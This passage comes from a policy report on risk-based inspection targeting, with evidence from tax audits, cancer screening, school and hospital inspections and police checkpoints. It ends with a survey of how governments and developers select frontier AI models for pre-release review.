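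Audits that never took place cannot easily explain the result. Even if the comparison counts them as finding nothing, a 17-point gap in completion rates could produce a 47% shortfall only if inspectors had completed barely a third of the audits they chose themselves. Inspectors may also have put less effort into cases they had not picked. They were competing with the algorithm, and effort can vary much more in a tax audit than in a check of a fridge's temperature.

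*How to target enforcement at scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on the experiment, offers a simpler explanation. It found that both methods uncovered the same rate of evasion, but inspectors chose larger firms on average and so brought in more in fines. A score that ranks firms by their likelihood of cheating, or by the share of tax they hide, ignores their size, which is the same mistake as ranking the bakery and the cold store by probability alone.

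Neither half of the Senegalese programme was random, so the experiment can't be used to compare targeting with a lottery. It shows only that this score was a worse way to target than the inspectors' own judgement. The result may not apply to other kinds of tax work in Senegal. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, studied the valuation of buildings for property tax there. They attribute the gap in performance to officials' limited knowledge, not to collusion with taxpayers, and see algorithms as a promising way to bring more people into the tax system. Officials probably know the country's large firms fairly well but can't know thousands of ordinary houses, which would explain why a formula adds more for property tax.

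### Screening women according to risk

Unlike these studies, the WISDOM trial in the United States compared two complete policies for breast cancer screening. Esserman and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Based vs Annual Breast Cancer Screening*, report that the trial randomly assigned 28,372 women aged 40 to 74 to either a mammogram every year or a schedule based on their own risk. The risk estimate combined family history, breast density and other standard factors with a genetic test, which looked for harmful variants in nine genes and added up the small effects of many common variants.

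| Risk group | Approximate share of women | Recommended screening |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 26% | None until age 50, or until the estimated risk rises |
| Average | 62% | A mammogram every two years |
| Elevated | 8% | A mammogram every year, with advice on reducing risk |
| Highest | 2% | A mammogram and an MRI scan each year, six months apart, with advice on reducing risk |

Most women in the risk-based group were therefore advised to have fewer scans than women in the annual group, and a few to have many more. The trial mainly tested whether this would let dangerous tumours grow, by counting cancers at stage IIB or later, which are typically large or have already reached the lymph nodes. There were 30 a year per 100,000 women in the risk-based group and 48 in the annual group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 40 fewer to 4 more with risk-based screening, so it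 was at least not much worse, but the trial cannot show that it was better.

The researchers had also expected fewer biopsies, in which a doctor removes tissue to test a suspicious finding, but biopsy rates did not fall. One likely reason is that the programme moved scans from women who rarely need a biopsy to women who often do. MRI also finds many harmless abnormalities. An authority that targets its inspections well should likewise expect that inspecting fewer safe subjects may not reduce follow-up work.

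About 18,000 other women joined the study but preferred to choose their own screening schedule, and 89% of them chose the risk-based one. The genetic test also found risk that a questionnaire would have missed, because about 30% of the women with a harmful variant reported no family history of breast cancer.

The objections are mostly about how much the main result shows. Advanced cancers were rare in both groups, and tumour stage is only a proxy for death, the outcome screening is meant to prevent. About five years of follow-up is too short to count deaths reliably. Some women also ignored their recommended schedule, which made the two groups more alike and made it easier for the trial to show that one policy was no worse than the other. The choice of comparison also favoured the risk-based programme on the number of scans saved. American guidelines differ, and the US Preventive Services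 Task Force recommends a mammogram only every two years. Compared with that schedule, the risk-based programme would save far fewer scans and would still have to pay for the genetic tests.

A European trial, MyPeBS, will help with some of this. It assigned about 53,000 women in six countries to either risk-based screening or their country's usual programme, which in most places is a mammogram every two or three years. The trial finished recruiting in 2023 and follows each woman for four years, so follow-up will end in 2027.

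Even with these objections, WISDOM is the best evidence that an authority can cut back on checking low-risk subjects without an obvious increase in harm. Its researchers decided in advance who would be screened less, then followed them. The lung-cancer trial supports the same conclusion, but only through an analysis that sorted participants by risk afterwards.

### A score that could not find bad hospitals

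The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health care in England, built a score called Intelligent Monitoring to help decide which hospital trusts to inspect first. A trust runs one or more public hospitals. The score combined indicators such as death rates, waiting times and staff surveys, and placed each trust in one of six risk bands.

The CQC was also sending large expert teams to every trust and rating each one outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. This allowed an unusually fair test of the scores, because low-risk trusts received a full inspection too. Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, compared the scores of 103 trusts with the ratings that followed.

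The scores did not predict the ratings. Griffiths and colleagues treated the three riskiest bands as a warning and the two lowest ratings as poor performance. Eleven trusts with a warning were performing well, and 43 without one were performing poorly. The score classified 48% of the trusts correctly, slightly worse than tossing a coin.

Its higher accuracy at picking out the very worst trusts is misleading. Using the top band alone to predict an "inadequate" rating was right 73% of the time, but only 13 of the 103 trusts were inadequate, so predicting that none would be was right 87% of the time. The top band contained about 27 trusts, including 6 of the 13 inadequate ones. That is a yield of about 22%, compared with 13% for trusts chosen at random, and with so few trusts the difference could easily be chance.

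The score may have predicted inspection ratings badly partly because of the ratings themselves. Each rating is a judgement by a team of people over a few days, and two teams might rate the same hospital differently. If the ratings are unreliable, even a perfect measure of quality would predict them badly. Either way, the CQC could not use the score to decide which trusts to leave until last.

### What separates the successes from the failures

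The amount of data explains little. Boston's average of past violations did about as well as a model with thousands of reviews, while the CQC's broad set of indicators did no better than chance. How closely the data relate to the fault an inspector is looking for seems to matter more. A restaurant's past violations are earlier measurements of the same thing, and a cluster of customers searching for symptoms is a fairly direct sign of a current problem. A hospital's death rate depends on how ill its patients were as well as its care, and it may be months old by the time anyone uses it. An authority can check this cheaply before it builds anything by comparing each indicator with the results of random inspections.

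A score also has to predict the outcome the programme is meant to achieve. Senegal's tax authority wanted revenue, and its score found cheats at the same rate as inspectors but raised less because the cheats it found were smaller. Even an accurate score can add little if the wrong inspection follows. WISDOM matched the screening to each group's risk, for example by adding MRI for the women most likely to have a tumour that a mammogram would miss.

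The evidence on overrides is mixed. Boston's inspectors replaced better choices with worse ones, while Senegal's had good reason to prefer their own. An authority cannot assume that it resembles either case. Asking its inspectors won't show which one it resembles, because 70% of the departments that Glaeser and colleagues interviewed rated inspectors' discretion as very important, whether or not anyone had measured its value.

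The authority can test whether inspectors choose better than the score with a small experiment. Each month, inspectors would list the subjects they would visit first, and the authority would make a second list from the scores. It would then pick at random from the names that appear on only one list, taking some from each, and make those visits compulsory. Because inspectors could not skip the unpromising ones, the results would show which list was better, without the doubt about the Boston figures. The authority could then let inspectors override the score in the kinds of case where their choices did better, and require a written reason for overriding it in others. None of the programmes above did this, although Boston would have had to do little more than make visits to some of the names on its shuffled lists compulsory.

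## What happens to those who are left uninspected?

A targeted programme leaves most of the population uninspected most of the time, whether a score or an inspector chooses the targets. Without visits, a good school or a clean kitchen may drift, getting worse for ordinary reasons such as a change of manager. Exploitation happens when people work out whom the inspectors skip and deliberately arrange to be among them. A score can also go stale when the facts that used to identify bad subjects no longer do.

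Each process increases the number of problems inspectors miss, but the remedies differ. For example, reinspecting every few years limits drift but does little about people who know when the next visit is due.

### Schools exempt from inspection

In 2012 the Department for Education exempted England's top-rated ("outstanding") primary and secondary schools from routine inspection, to reduce the burden on them and give them more freedom. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, could still visit if exam results, staffing data or complaints raised concerns, or if a school changed significantly, such as by adding another age group. The exemption ended in 2020.

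Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022) reports the results of full, graded inspections at 371 formerly exempt schools in the 2021/22 school year. Only 17% remained outstanding, while 62% dropped to good and 21% dropped to one of the two lowest grades, requires improvement or inadequate. More serious failings were rarer, and inspectors judged the arrangements for keeping children safe ineffective at only 3% of the schools.

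Among formerly exempt English primary schools, 21% had one of the two lowest grades at their latest inspection, compared with 10% of all English primaries. For secondary schools there was almost no difference (21% of those formerly exempt and 20% overall). But 21% is still high for a group that the government had considered safe enough to leave uninspected.

These 371 schools were not a random sample. Ofsted started with the schools that had gone longest without inspection, an average of more than 13 years. As it moved on to more recently inspected schools, the share keeping the top grade rose from 16% in 2021/22 to 21% in 2022/23 and 36% in the last four months of 2023, according to Ofsted's *Main findings* (2024). Whittaker's *More 'outstanding' schools keep top Ofsted grade, but why?* later reported 40% for a whole year, along with complaints from heads of the schools inspected first that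 the order had disadvantaged them. The first year's 17% therefore probably overstates how much exempt schools in general had declined.

But there was also a bias in the other direction. Most schools with worrying data had already been inspected during the exemption, and about 1,900 of the original 3,900 had lost the grade. The schools that had waited longest were those whose data had never caused enough concern to prompt an inspection. A random draw from all the exempt schools would have avoided both biases.

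A lower grade also doesn't prove that a school got worse. Ofsted had not inspected 82% of the exempt schools under either of the frameworks it had used since 2015, and the current one puts more emphasis on the curriculum. For about a fifth of the exempt schools, the last inspection was one of the lighter ones from 2006 to 2009. Chris Russell, Ofsted's national director of education, said in Schools Week's *Outstanding schools not inspected for 15 years downgraded in first Ofsted reports* that a school that moves from outstanding to good may have improved. Some schools were presumably also lucky to get their old top grade, so they would probably get a lower one at the next inspection even if they hadn't changed.

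The figures are stronger evidence that Ofsted's risk assessments were poor at identifying declining schools. During the exemption, Ofsted made 2,900 inspections of outstanding schools because of a concern or a major change, and in 71% of them the school lost its top grade. Among the schools that had passed every risk assessment for 13 years, the share was 83%. The two groups had different kinds of inspection at different times, so the 12-point gap means little. But if the assessments had identified declining schools well, the schools they cleared should have done much better than the ones they flagged.

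Many schools also became academies, which are state schools outside local authority control. An academy was legally a new school, but it inherited its predecessor's exemption. Academies and free schools (a similar type) rose from 2% to 45% of outstanding schools. The change of status does not seem to have done harm, since academies kept the top grade more often than other schools did. But a school could still hold a grade from 2008 after changing its head, its governors and its legal form.

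The Department for Education eventually acknowledged, in *88% of schools now rated good or outstanding* (2022), that the exemption had deprived parents of up-to-date information and left many schools without the challenge of regular inspection.

### When people know where inspectors won't go

Schools had little to gain by planning around their exemption, but a firm that breaks the rules on purpose has more. An exemption saves an honest bakery a few hours with an inspector, but it lets a bakery that sells mislabelled meat keep its illegal profit. The dishonest firm therefore has more reason to make an effort to qualify, such as splitting in two to stay below a size threshold.

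Suppose the invented population of 10,000 from earlier consists of firms, and inspectors visit only the riskiest tenth, where they find 45 of the 50 bad firms in that group. Now suppose 30 of those 50 learn the rule and change just enough to get a low score. The inspectors visit the remaining 970 firms and find 18 bad ones, so the yield per inspection falls from 4.5% to 1.9%. There are still 100 bad firms in the population, and the inspectors now miss 82 of them instead of 55. An authority that looked only at its yield might think businesses had become more honest.

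Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of reaction in a randomised trial with police in the Indian state of Rajasthan, reported in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*. The trial covered 223 police stations in an area that had previously had almost no checks for drunk driving. The police chief at each station named the three best roads for catching drunk drivers. Some stations held every checkpoint on the best road, others rotated at random among the three, and a control group held none. The stations with checkpoints ran one, two or three a week, from 7 to 10 pm, for one to three months.

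Across all the stations with checkpoints, night-time accidents fell by 17% and night-time deaths by 25% over the crackdown and the three months after it. (The paper's abstract credits these figures to rotating checkpoints alone, but the results section gives them for both kinds together.) Nearly all of the improvement came from rotation:

| Checkpoints | Night-time accidents | Night-time deaths |
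|---|---|---|
| Rotating among three roads | 35% fewer | 36% fewer (p < 0.08) |
| Always on the best road | No significant change | No significant change |

The difference between rotating and fixed checkpoints was statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths. More frequent checks helped only where the location was a surprise, according to *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that supported the trial.

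Drivers seem to have quickly learned to avoid the fixed checkpoints. Police caught fewer drunk drivers per night there as the weeks passed, and fewer still where they held checkpoints more often. At rotating checkpoints, the number caught held steady, even though two of the three roads were expected to be worse places to find drunk drivers. Accident records showed little sign that drunk driving was declining, though a police chief who counted only arrests at the fixed checkpoint could easily have concluded that it was.

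It is less clear where the drivers went. In the week after the campaign, police held one last checkpoint on the second-best road. Compared with the control areas, they found 63% fewer drunk drivers where checkpoints had rotated between roads, and 32% fewer even where police had only ever checked the best road. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that drivers who met police on one main road expected to meet them on the other. Some may have used smaller roads instead. In the areas with fixed checkpoints, the deterrent effect on the second road wore off after about 39 days.

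Whether unpredictable checks work better than concentrated ones can depend on what drivers already believe. Banerjee and colleagues used the trial to estimate how drivers form beliefs about the police, then simulated other campaigns. Given what drivers believed at the start, the best campaign lasted 100 days, long enough to convince them that police were checking every road. If drivers had already had accurate beliefs about the police's strategy, the best campaign would have lasted 20 days, with 90% of the checkpoints on the favourite road. These results come from a model, and the accident records don't show which drivers had been drinking. But the results fit the earlier evidence from US workplaces, where employers did not react to a target list that OSHA kept from them.

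### The square-root rule

Even if no one exploits the targeting, an authority can rely too heavily on risk. Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, considered a search for one offender in a large population when the screeners cannot remember whom they have already cleared. Airport security is his main example. He found that the chance of a check should be proportional to the square root of a person's risk, so someone 100 times as likely to be the offender should be checked 10 times as often.

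To see why, let *p*ᵢ be the probability that person *i* is the offender, and *q*ᵢ the chance that any one check falls on that person. If *i* is the offender, the screeners will need 1/*q*ᵢ checks on average to reach them. The average over everyone who might be the offender is therefore:

average number of checks = Σ *p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ

Moving a small amount of checking from one person to another stops helping when *p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ² is the same for everyone, that is, when *q*ᵢ is proportional to √*p*ᵢ.

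If screeners instead check people in direct proportion to their risk, every term in the sum equals one, so the average is the number of people. Checking everyone equally gives the same average. Targeting in proportion to risk therefore gains nothing, because the screeners keep stopping the same high-risk people, nearly all of whom are innocent.

Suppose (again with invented figures) that an airport has 10,000 regular passengers, of whom 100 are each 100 times as likely to be the offender as any of the other 9,900. The high-risk group then has about a 50% chance of including the offender.

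| How screeners choose | Share of checks on the 100 high-risk passengers | Average checks to find the offender |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 1% | 10,000 |
| In proportion to risk | 50% | 10,000 |
| In proportion to the square root of risk | 9% | about 5,970 |
| Highest risk first, nobody twice | All of the first 100 | about 2,540 |

The last row shows how much the result depends on screeners having no record of whom they have checked. If they can cross off the people they have cleared, they should start with the riskiest and work down. Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, worked through 16 versions of the problem and found that, with a perfect test, the square-root rule is optimal only if the screeners can neither control the order of checks nor avoid repeating them. If the test can miss the offender, the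 rule becomes √(*p*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ), where *s*ᵢ is the test's sensitivity for person *i*, so people the test is more likely to miss need more checks.

The rule also assumes that there will always be another chance to catch someone who was missed. In 2010 Press used the argument against racial profiling, saying that profiling was no better than uniform random checks at catching terrorists (UT Austin Computer Science, *Racial Profiling to Limit Terror Attacks Is Fundamentally Flawed*, 2010). *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports* (Meng, 2012) objects that airport screeners have to stop an attacker before the flight, so they should aim to minimise the chance that the attacker gets through on that attempt.

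In Meng's example, screeners can check 220 of 880 passengers, one of whom is a terrorist. Forty passengers each have a 1 in 100 chance of being the terrorist, 200 each have a 1 in 400 chance, and the other 640 each have a 1 in 6,400 chance. The terrorist escapes 15% of the time if screeners check the riskiest 220, about 34% under the square-root rule, and 75% under uniform random checks. Meng says this is not a defence of ethnic profiling, which people can reject on other grounds. He also shows that as the number of chances to catch the offender grows, the best policy approaches checking everyone equally.

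All of these results assume that the risks are known and fixed and that there is exactly one offender. An ordinary inspectorate faces an unknown number of offenders, estimates their risks with error, and must deal with people who change their behaviour in response. It also keeps records, so it has no reason to copy the square-root rule directly. Its situation is closer to the one Press analyses when a clean result soon goes out of date. If a restaurant can become dirty again within weeks of a visit, leaving it uninspected for two years makes little sense.

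### How a score goes stale

A risk score can miss a change even when nobody is trying to evade it. Suppose a customs office can open 500 consignments a month. About 10% of shoe consignments declare too low a value, compared with 1% of everything else, so officers open only shoes and find about 50 false declarations a month. Then the rate falls to 2% for shoes and rises to 10% for toys. Officers who still open only shoes now find about 10 a month. They can see that something has changed, but because they never open toys, they can't tell from their records where to look instead.

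Suppose instead that the office had always set aside 100 of its 500 monthly openings for random draws from the 9,000 consignments a month that are not shoes, of which 1,000 are toys. Before the change, it would have found about 41 false declarations a month instead of 50. In the first six months after the change, the draws would include about 67 consignments of toys, six or seven of them with false declarations, which is enough to show that toys have become a problem. After updating its score, the office would again find about 41 a month, while an office without random draws would still find 10.

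On these figures, the random share means nine fewer finds a month while the score is good, and about 31 more a month once the score has gone stale and the office has corrected it. Overall, it increases finds if the score would otherwise be stale for roughly a quarter of the time or more. If the pattern of fraud never changed, the random share would only reduce the number of offenders caught. Some scores do stay accurate, as the OSHA models did when researchers tested them on later lists.

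### How large should the random share be?

If an authority checks a fraction *f* of the subjects it would otherwise skip, and *d* of those subjects are bad, the chance that the draw includes at least one bad subject is about:

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵈ

If a fraction *f* of subjects is drawn at random, each bad subject has a 1 − *f* chance of not being drawn, and multiplying these chances gives the probability that none of the bad subjects are drawn. If 5% of all subjects are drawn and ten of all subjects are bad, the chance of drawing at least one bad subject is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

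| Fraction checked at random | 1 bad subject | 10 bad subjects | 50 bad subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99% |
| 25% | 25% | 94% | More than 99.9% |

The fraction in this formula is a fraction of the subjects, not of the inspections, and the two can be very different. In the population of 10,000 firms with 1,000 inspections, an authority that makes 10% of its inspections at random visits only 100 of the 9,000 low-risk firms, or 1.1%. It has a 43% chance of visiting at least one of the 50 bad firms, and about a 40% chance of detecting at least one if inspections have 90% sensitivity.

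Repeating random inspections helps if the bad subjects stay bad. An authority that inspects a new random 5% of subjects every year has a 92% chance of picking at least one of ten bad subjects within five years. Waiting that long may be acceptable for inaccurate shop scales but far too slow for a hazard that could kill people next month.

A single find shows that a problem exists, but not how common it is. If a 5% draw turns up three bad subjects, the best estimate is 60 in the whole group, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 175. A common problem is much easier to measure. A 5% random draw from England's exempt schools would have added 170 to 195 visits a year to the roughly 360 that Ofsted was already making. If 21% of the schools had fallen below good, one year's draw would have shown it to within about six percentage points, and the government would not have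 needed to wait eight years to find out.

### Do random audits deter?

Random audits can also prevent violations, if people know about them and the penalty is large enough. A firm that cares only about money will break a rule when:

gain > chance of inspection × sensitivity × penalty

Suppose that breaking a rule gains a firm £1,000. If the firm has a 5% chance of being inspected and inspections catch 90% of violations, a £50,000 fine has an expected cost of £2,250, so the firm should comply. With a £10,000 fine, the expected cost is only £450, and the same random audits would not deter it. A firm with a guaranteed exemption from inspection faces no expected cost, however large the fine. Introducing a small chance of inspection can therefore change behaviour more than slightly increasing an already high chance, provided that the penalty is large compared with the gain.

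The US Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, tried random audits after the 1976 elections. *Random Audits and Regulatory Compliance*, written for The Regulatory Review by two scholars who have studied the programme, explains that the commission could not audit every House of Representatives campaign, so it used a computer to pick 10% of the seats at random. It found violations in 43% of the audits. The rules were new, and many candidates may not have understood them.

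The two scholars argue that this programme's random audits encourage compliance, but they do not report a measurement of its effect on compliance. The 43% figure measures how common violations were at the start. To show deterrence, a study would have to compare later violations among candidates who faced a chance of audit with violations among similar candidates who did not. The checkpoint trial in Rajasthan made that sort of comparison and is much better evidence of deterrence.

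The commission's experience shows how a random programme can lose political support. It told journalists that the audits were routine but did not publish the list of seats it had drawn. Voters who later heard that their representative had been audited might have assumed that someone suspected wrongdoing, which was unfair to the 57% with no violations. Members of Congress complained at oversight hearings, questioned the random selection and then cut off the funding. California's campaign finance regulator draws names in public and lists them on its website, so everyone can see that selection is not an accusation. But announcing names in advance gives those selected time to fix problems before they are checked. A restaurant could clean its kitchen, for example, though advance notice matters little for campaign accounts that have already been filed.

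### Cheaper ways to watch low-risk subjects

An authority that cannot routinely visit everyone has several other options. The table applies some of them to a group of 3,400 schools, the size of the exempt group in 2020. The visit numbers are simple arithmetic, and the five-year cycle is only an example.

| Option | Visits a year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor data and complaints | Only those that a warning triggers | Misses problems that don't show up in the data |
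| Draw 5% at random | 170 full | Half of the schools would still be unvisited after 13 years |
| Full visit every five years | 680 full | Expensive, and schools can predict the date |
| Light visit every five years, with a full one if there are concerns | 680 light, plus about 220 to 400 full | Saves money only if few schools need a second visit |

Monitoring data is the cheapest option, and it works if it measures the problem directly, as past violations did for Boston's restaurants. The exempt schools show the danger of relying on it alone. It also helps to have certain events, such as a new owner or a merger, trigger a visit, since the old result may no longer describe the same organisation. Ofsted could already do this for some changes, but schools that converted to academies kept their exemption.

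The authority can also ask low-risk businesses to inspect themselves or to buy a certificate from a private auditor. This moves the cost from the authority to the business without necessarily reducing it, and it tempts whoever writes the report to make it favorable. A few random visits would show whether the reports are accurate, and so whether a certificate meets Hampton's condition for counting in a risk assessment.

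Ofsted now uses light visits as a compromise for outstanding schools that had a full inspection fairly recently. These "ungraded" inspections cannot change a school's overall grade, but they can lead to a full inspection a year or so later. In 2021/22 they raised concerns at 59% of 130 formerly exempt schools. Schools Week's *Schools keeping top Ofsted grade almost doubled last year* reports lower figures for outstanding schools, falling from 53% to 39% and then 32% over three years.

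Whether this saves money depends on how many schools need a second visit. If a light visit costs a fraction *c* of a full one and a share *p* of schools then need a full one, the two-stage system is cheaper than giving every school a full visit only when *c* + *p* is less than 1. With concerns at 59% of schools, a light visit would have to cost less than 41% of a full one; with concerns at 32%, it would have to cost less than 68%. Light visits therefore suit groups in which problems are rare, as long as the visits are sensitive enough to detect them.

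A small random draw informs the authority better than it protects the people who depend on any one school. With a 5% draw each year, a given school has a 66% chance of going eight years without a visit. A maximum interval, like the 36 months that the Paris MoU allows for low-risk ships, limits how long a problem can last, but a subject that knows the date can prepare for it. The two methods work better together, with a long maximum interval and a few random visits in between. If those visits find very little, the authority can lengthen the interval, but if they find many problems at places with two or three years still to wait, the interval is too long.

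## How are AI systems chosen for review before release?

An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from large amounts of data. The most capable ones, called frontier models, can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on their own. Port inspectors have a register of ships and Ofsted has a list of schools, but nobody keeps a complete register of AI models. Each rule therefore needs its own definition of a "covered model", meaning one selected for review or other duties.

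The main rules select models in very different ways:

| Rule | What selects a model or system | Who decides | What follows | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | Score on a classified test of hacking ability | Director of the National Security Agency | Government access for up to 30 days | Not on paper |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10²⁵ operations in training, or designation | Developer notifies; European Commission can designate | Developer tests the model and reports serious incidents | Yes |
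| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations in training; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developer | Published safety framework and incident reports | Yes (New York from January 2027) |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Intended use | Developer, using a list in the Act | An assessment, usually by the developer itself | Yes, once the duties apply |
| China's generative AI rules | A public service that could influence opinion | Provider and internet regulator | Security assessment and registration | Yes |

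Of these, only China's rules routinely put a government check between a general-purpose chatbot and the public.

### Measured capability

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, to measure how good AI models are at hacking and related tasks. They also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
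2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codebreaking, decides after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

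The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the public launch may come later. Every step after the first requires the developer's consent. The order also rules out reading this section as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Both the threshold and the test it applies to are secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order itself does not define a covered frontier model. It identifies three ways a dangerous model could escape detection: a major developer may refuse to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the problem.

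Keeping the threshold secret, as OSHA does with its target list, makes it hard for developers to aim just below it. But secrecy also prevents anyone outside government from checking whether the threshold is in the right place. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody independent would catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres take no money from AI developers and already have secure buildings and suitable staff, though an extra assessor would add time and cost.

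### How voluntary is the American review?

The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*) but did not publish it (Tucker, 2026, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*; CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but would not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). If the NSA gets that access, the threshold will matter much less, because the agency will see models on both sides of it.

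Some observers think the review is voluntary in name only. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system but notes that it is unclear which models it covers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, discuss a Senate bill that would forbid the release of advanced models without approval. They think the bill would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law.

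The experience of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, helps explain why. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, ten days after the order and lifted them on 30 June. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, apparently in the same episode. The government is also a major customer, and in February it had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance. After these events, a developer may not feel free to refuse a request for access.

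This is evidence of pressure, not of a licensing system with known rules. Formally, a developer can still release a model without review, and the government can then use other powers in response. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't count the models selected under it or find out whether officials have asked a developer to hold one back.

It is also unclear how independent the testers are. N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad* reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, was recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. Critics fear that politics will influence the findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

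### Training compute and revenue

A rule can avoid testing altogether by using a number that developers know before a model is finished. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. For most language models, a common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

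That would put it just below the threshold in the EU's AI Act (2024). The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its abilities or number of users. Developers of designated models must test them, including by simulating attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties are binding, but developers do the testing themselves and don't need the Commission's approval to release a model.

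California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts compute from both the original training and later modifications. Anyone who trains such a model must publish basic information about it on release. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and disclose summaries of their risk assessments. After amendments, New York's RAISE Act is close to California's law and uses the same two thresholds.

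Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. All three state laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028 (Tam, *United States*). The audit would cover the developer's compliance with its obligations, so a developer could pass without an outsider testing its newest model. Connecticut's law is narrower, covering internal channels for reporting risks and protection for whistleblowers.

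None of these laws makes release depend on a government review. Their thresholds determine which models are subject to disclosure, testing by the developer or, in Illinois, an audit. They don't determine which models the authorities inspect.

### Intended use

The EU AI Act also has a separate list of high-risk uses, which applies whatever the size of the model. One part covers AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices and machinery, if EU law already requires an outside body to assess the product. The other names eight areas:

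- biometrics, such as face recognition
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including credit and welfare benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

The same program is high-risk when an employer uses it to rank job applicants but not when a novelist uses it to check spelling. Even in a listed area, the Act exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a person to assess. The developer decides whether a system qualifies and must document the decision. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles individuals.

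For most uses on the second list, the developer also assesses its own system against the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality and human oversight. An independent body must assess some biometric systems, and products on the first list go through the outside assessment they already needed. The Act therefore selects many systems but requires outside review for only a minority.

### Registration for public services in China

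China's rules come closest to mass screening. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023), a provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and its provincial offices handle registration.

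A 2024 technical standard for the assessment lists 31 risks, from subversive political content to discrimination and breaches of privacy, and calls for providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering them. The provider can do the assessment itself or hire someone to do it, and the authorities can then run their own tests. The procedure is simpler for a company that builds its service on somebody else's registered model.

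The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, up from 302 three months earlier, and the number has risen since. Its lists omit services that failed or gave up, so outsiders cannot calculate a yield.

The coverage is broad but leaves out models that a company uses only internally. The assessment also mostly tests what a service might say, so a model that is very good at breaking into computers could still pass.

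### The developers' own triggers

Developers decide which of their own models get a full assessment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers agents (AI systems that act on their own) that substantially advance what is possible, even if only OpenAI staff use them. A smaller update needs a full assessment if the model's abilities rise unexpectedly. An older model needs a new full assessment if OpenAI changes its release conditions so much that the earlier one no longer applies, for example by letting customers download the model.

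Some developers have set numerical thresholds for how much a model must change before they evaluate it again. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, since replaced, called for a full assessment when a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last model fully assessed, or after six months' worth of improvements from further training. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so a developer that doubles both its compute and the efficiency of its training has quadrupled it. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024) aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The September 2025 version instead calls for a risk assessment when a new frontier model is first released, and another for later versions with meaningful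 new abilities.

These triggers are relative, while the ones in law are fixed. A relative trigger keeps up with progress without being amended, but its effect depends on which earlier model the developer uses for comparison. Suppose a developer does a full assessment only after a fourfold increase in effective compute, and doubles effective compute three times in a row. If it compares each model with the one before, it never does a full assessment, although the last model has eight times the effective compute of the first. If it compares each model with the last one it fully assessed, as Anthropic's rule required, the second doubling triggers an assessment.

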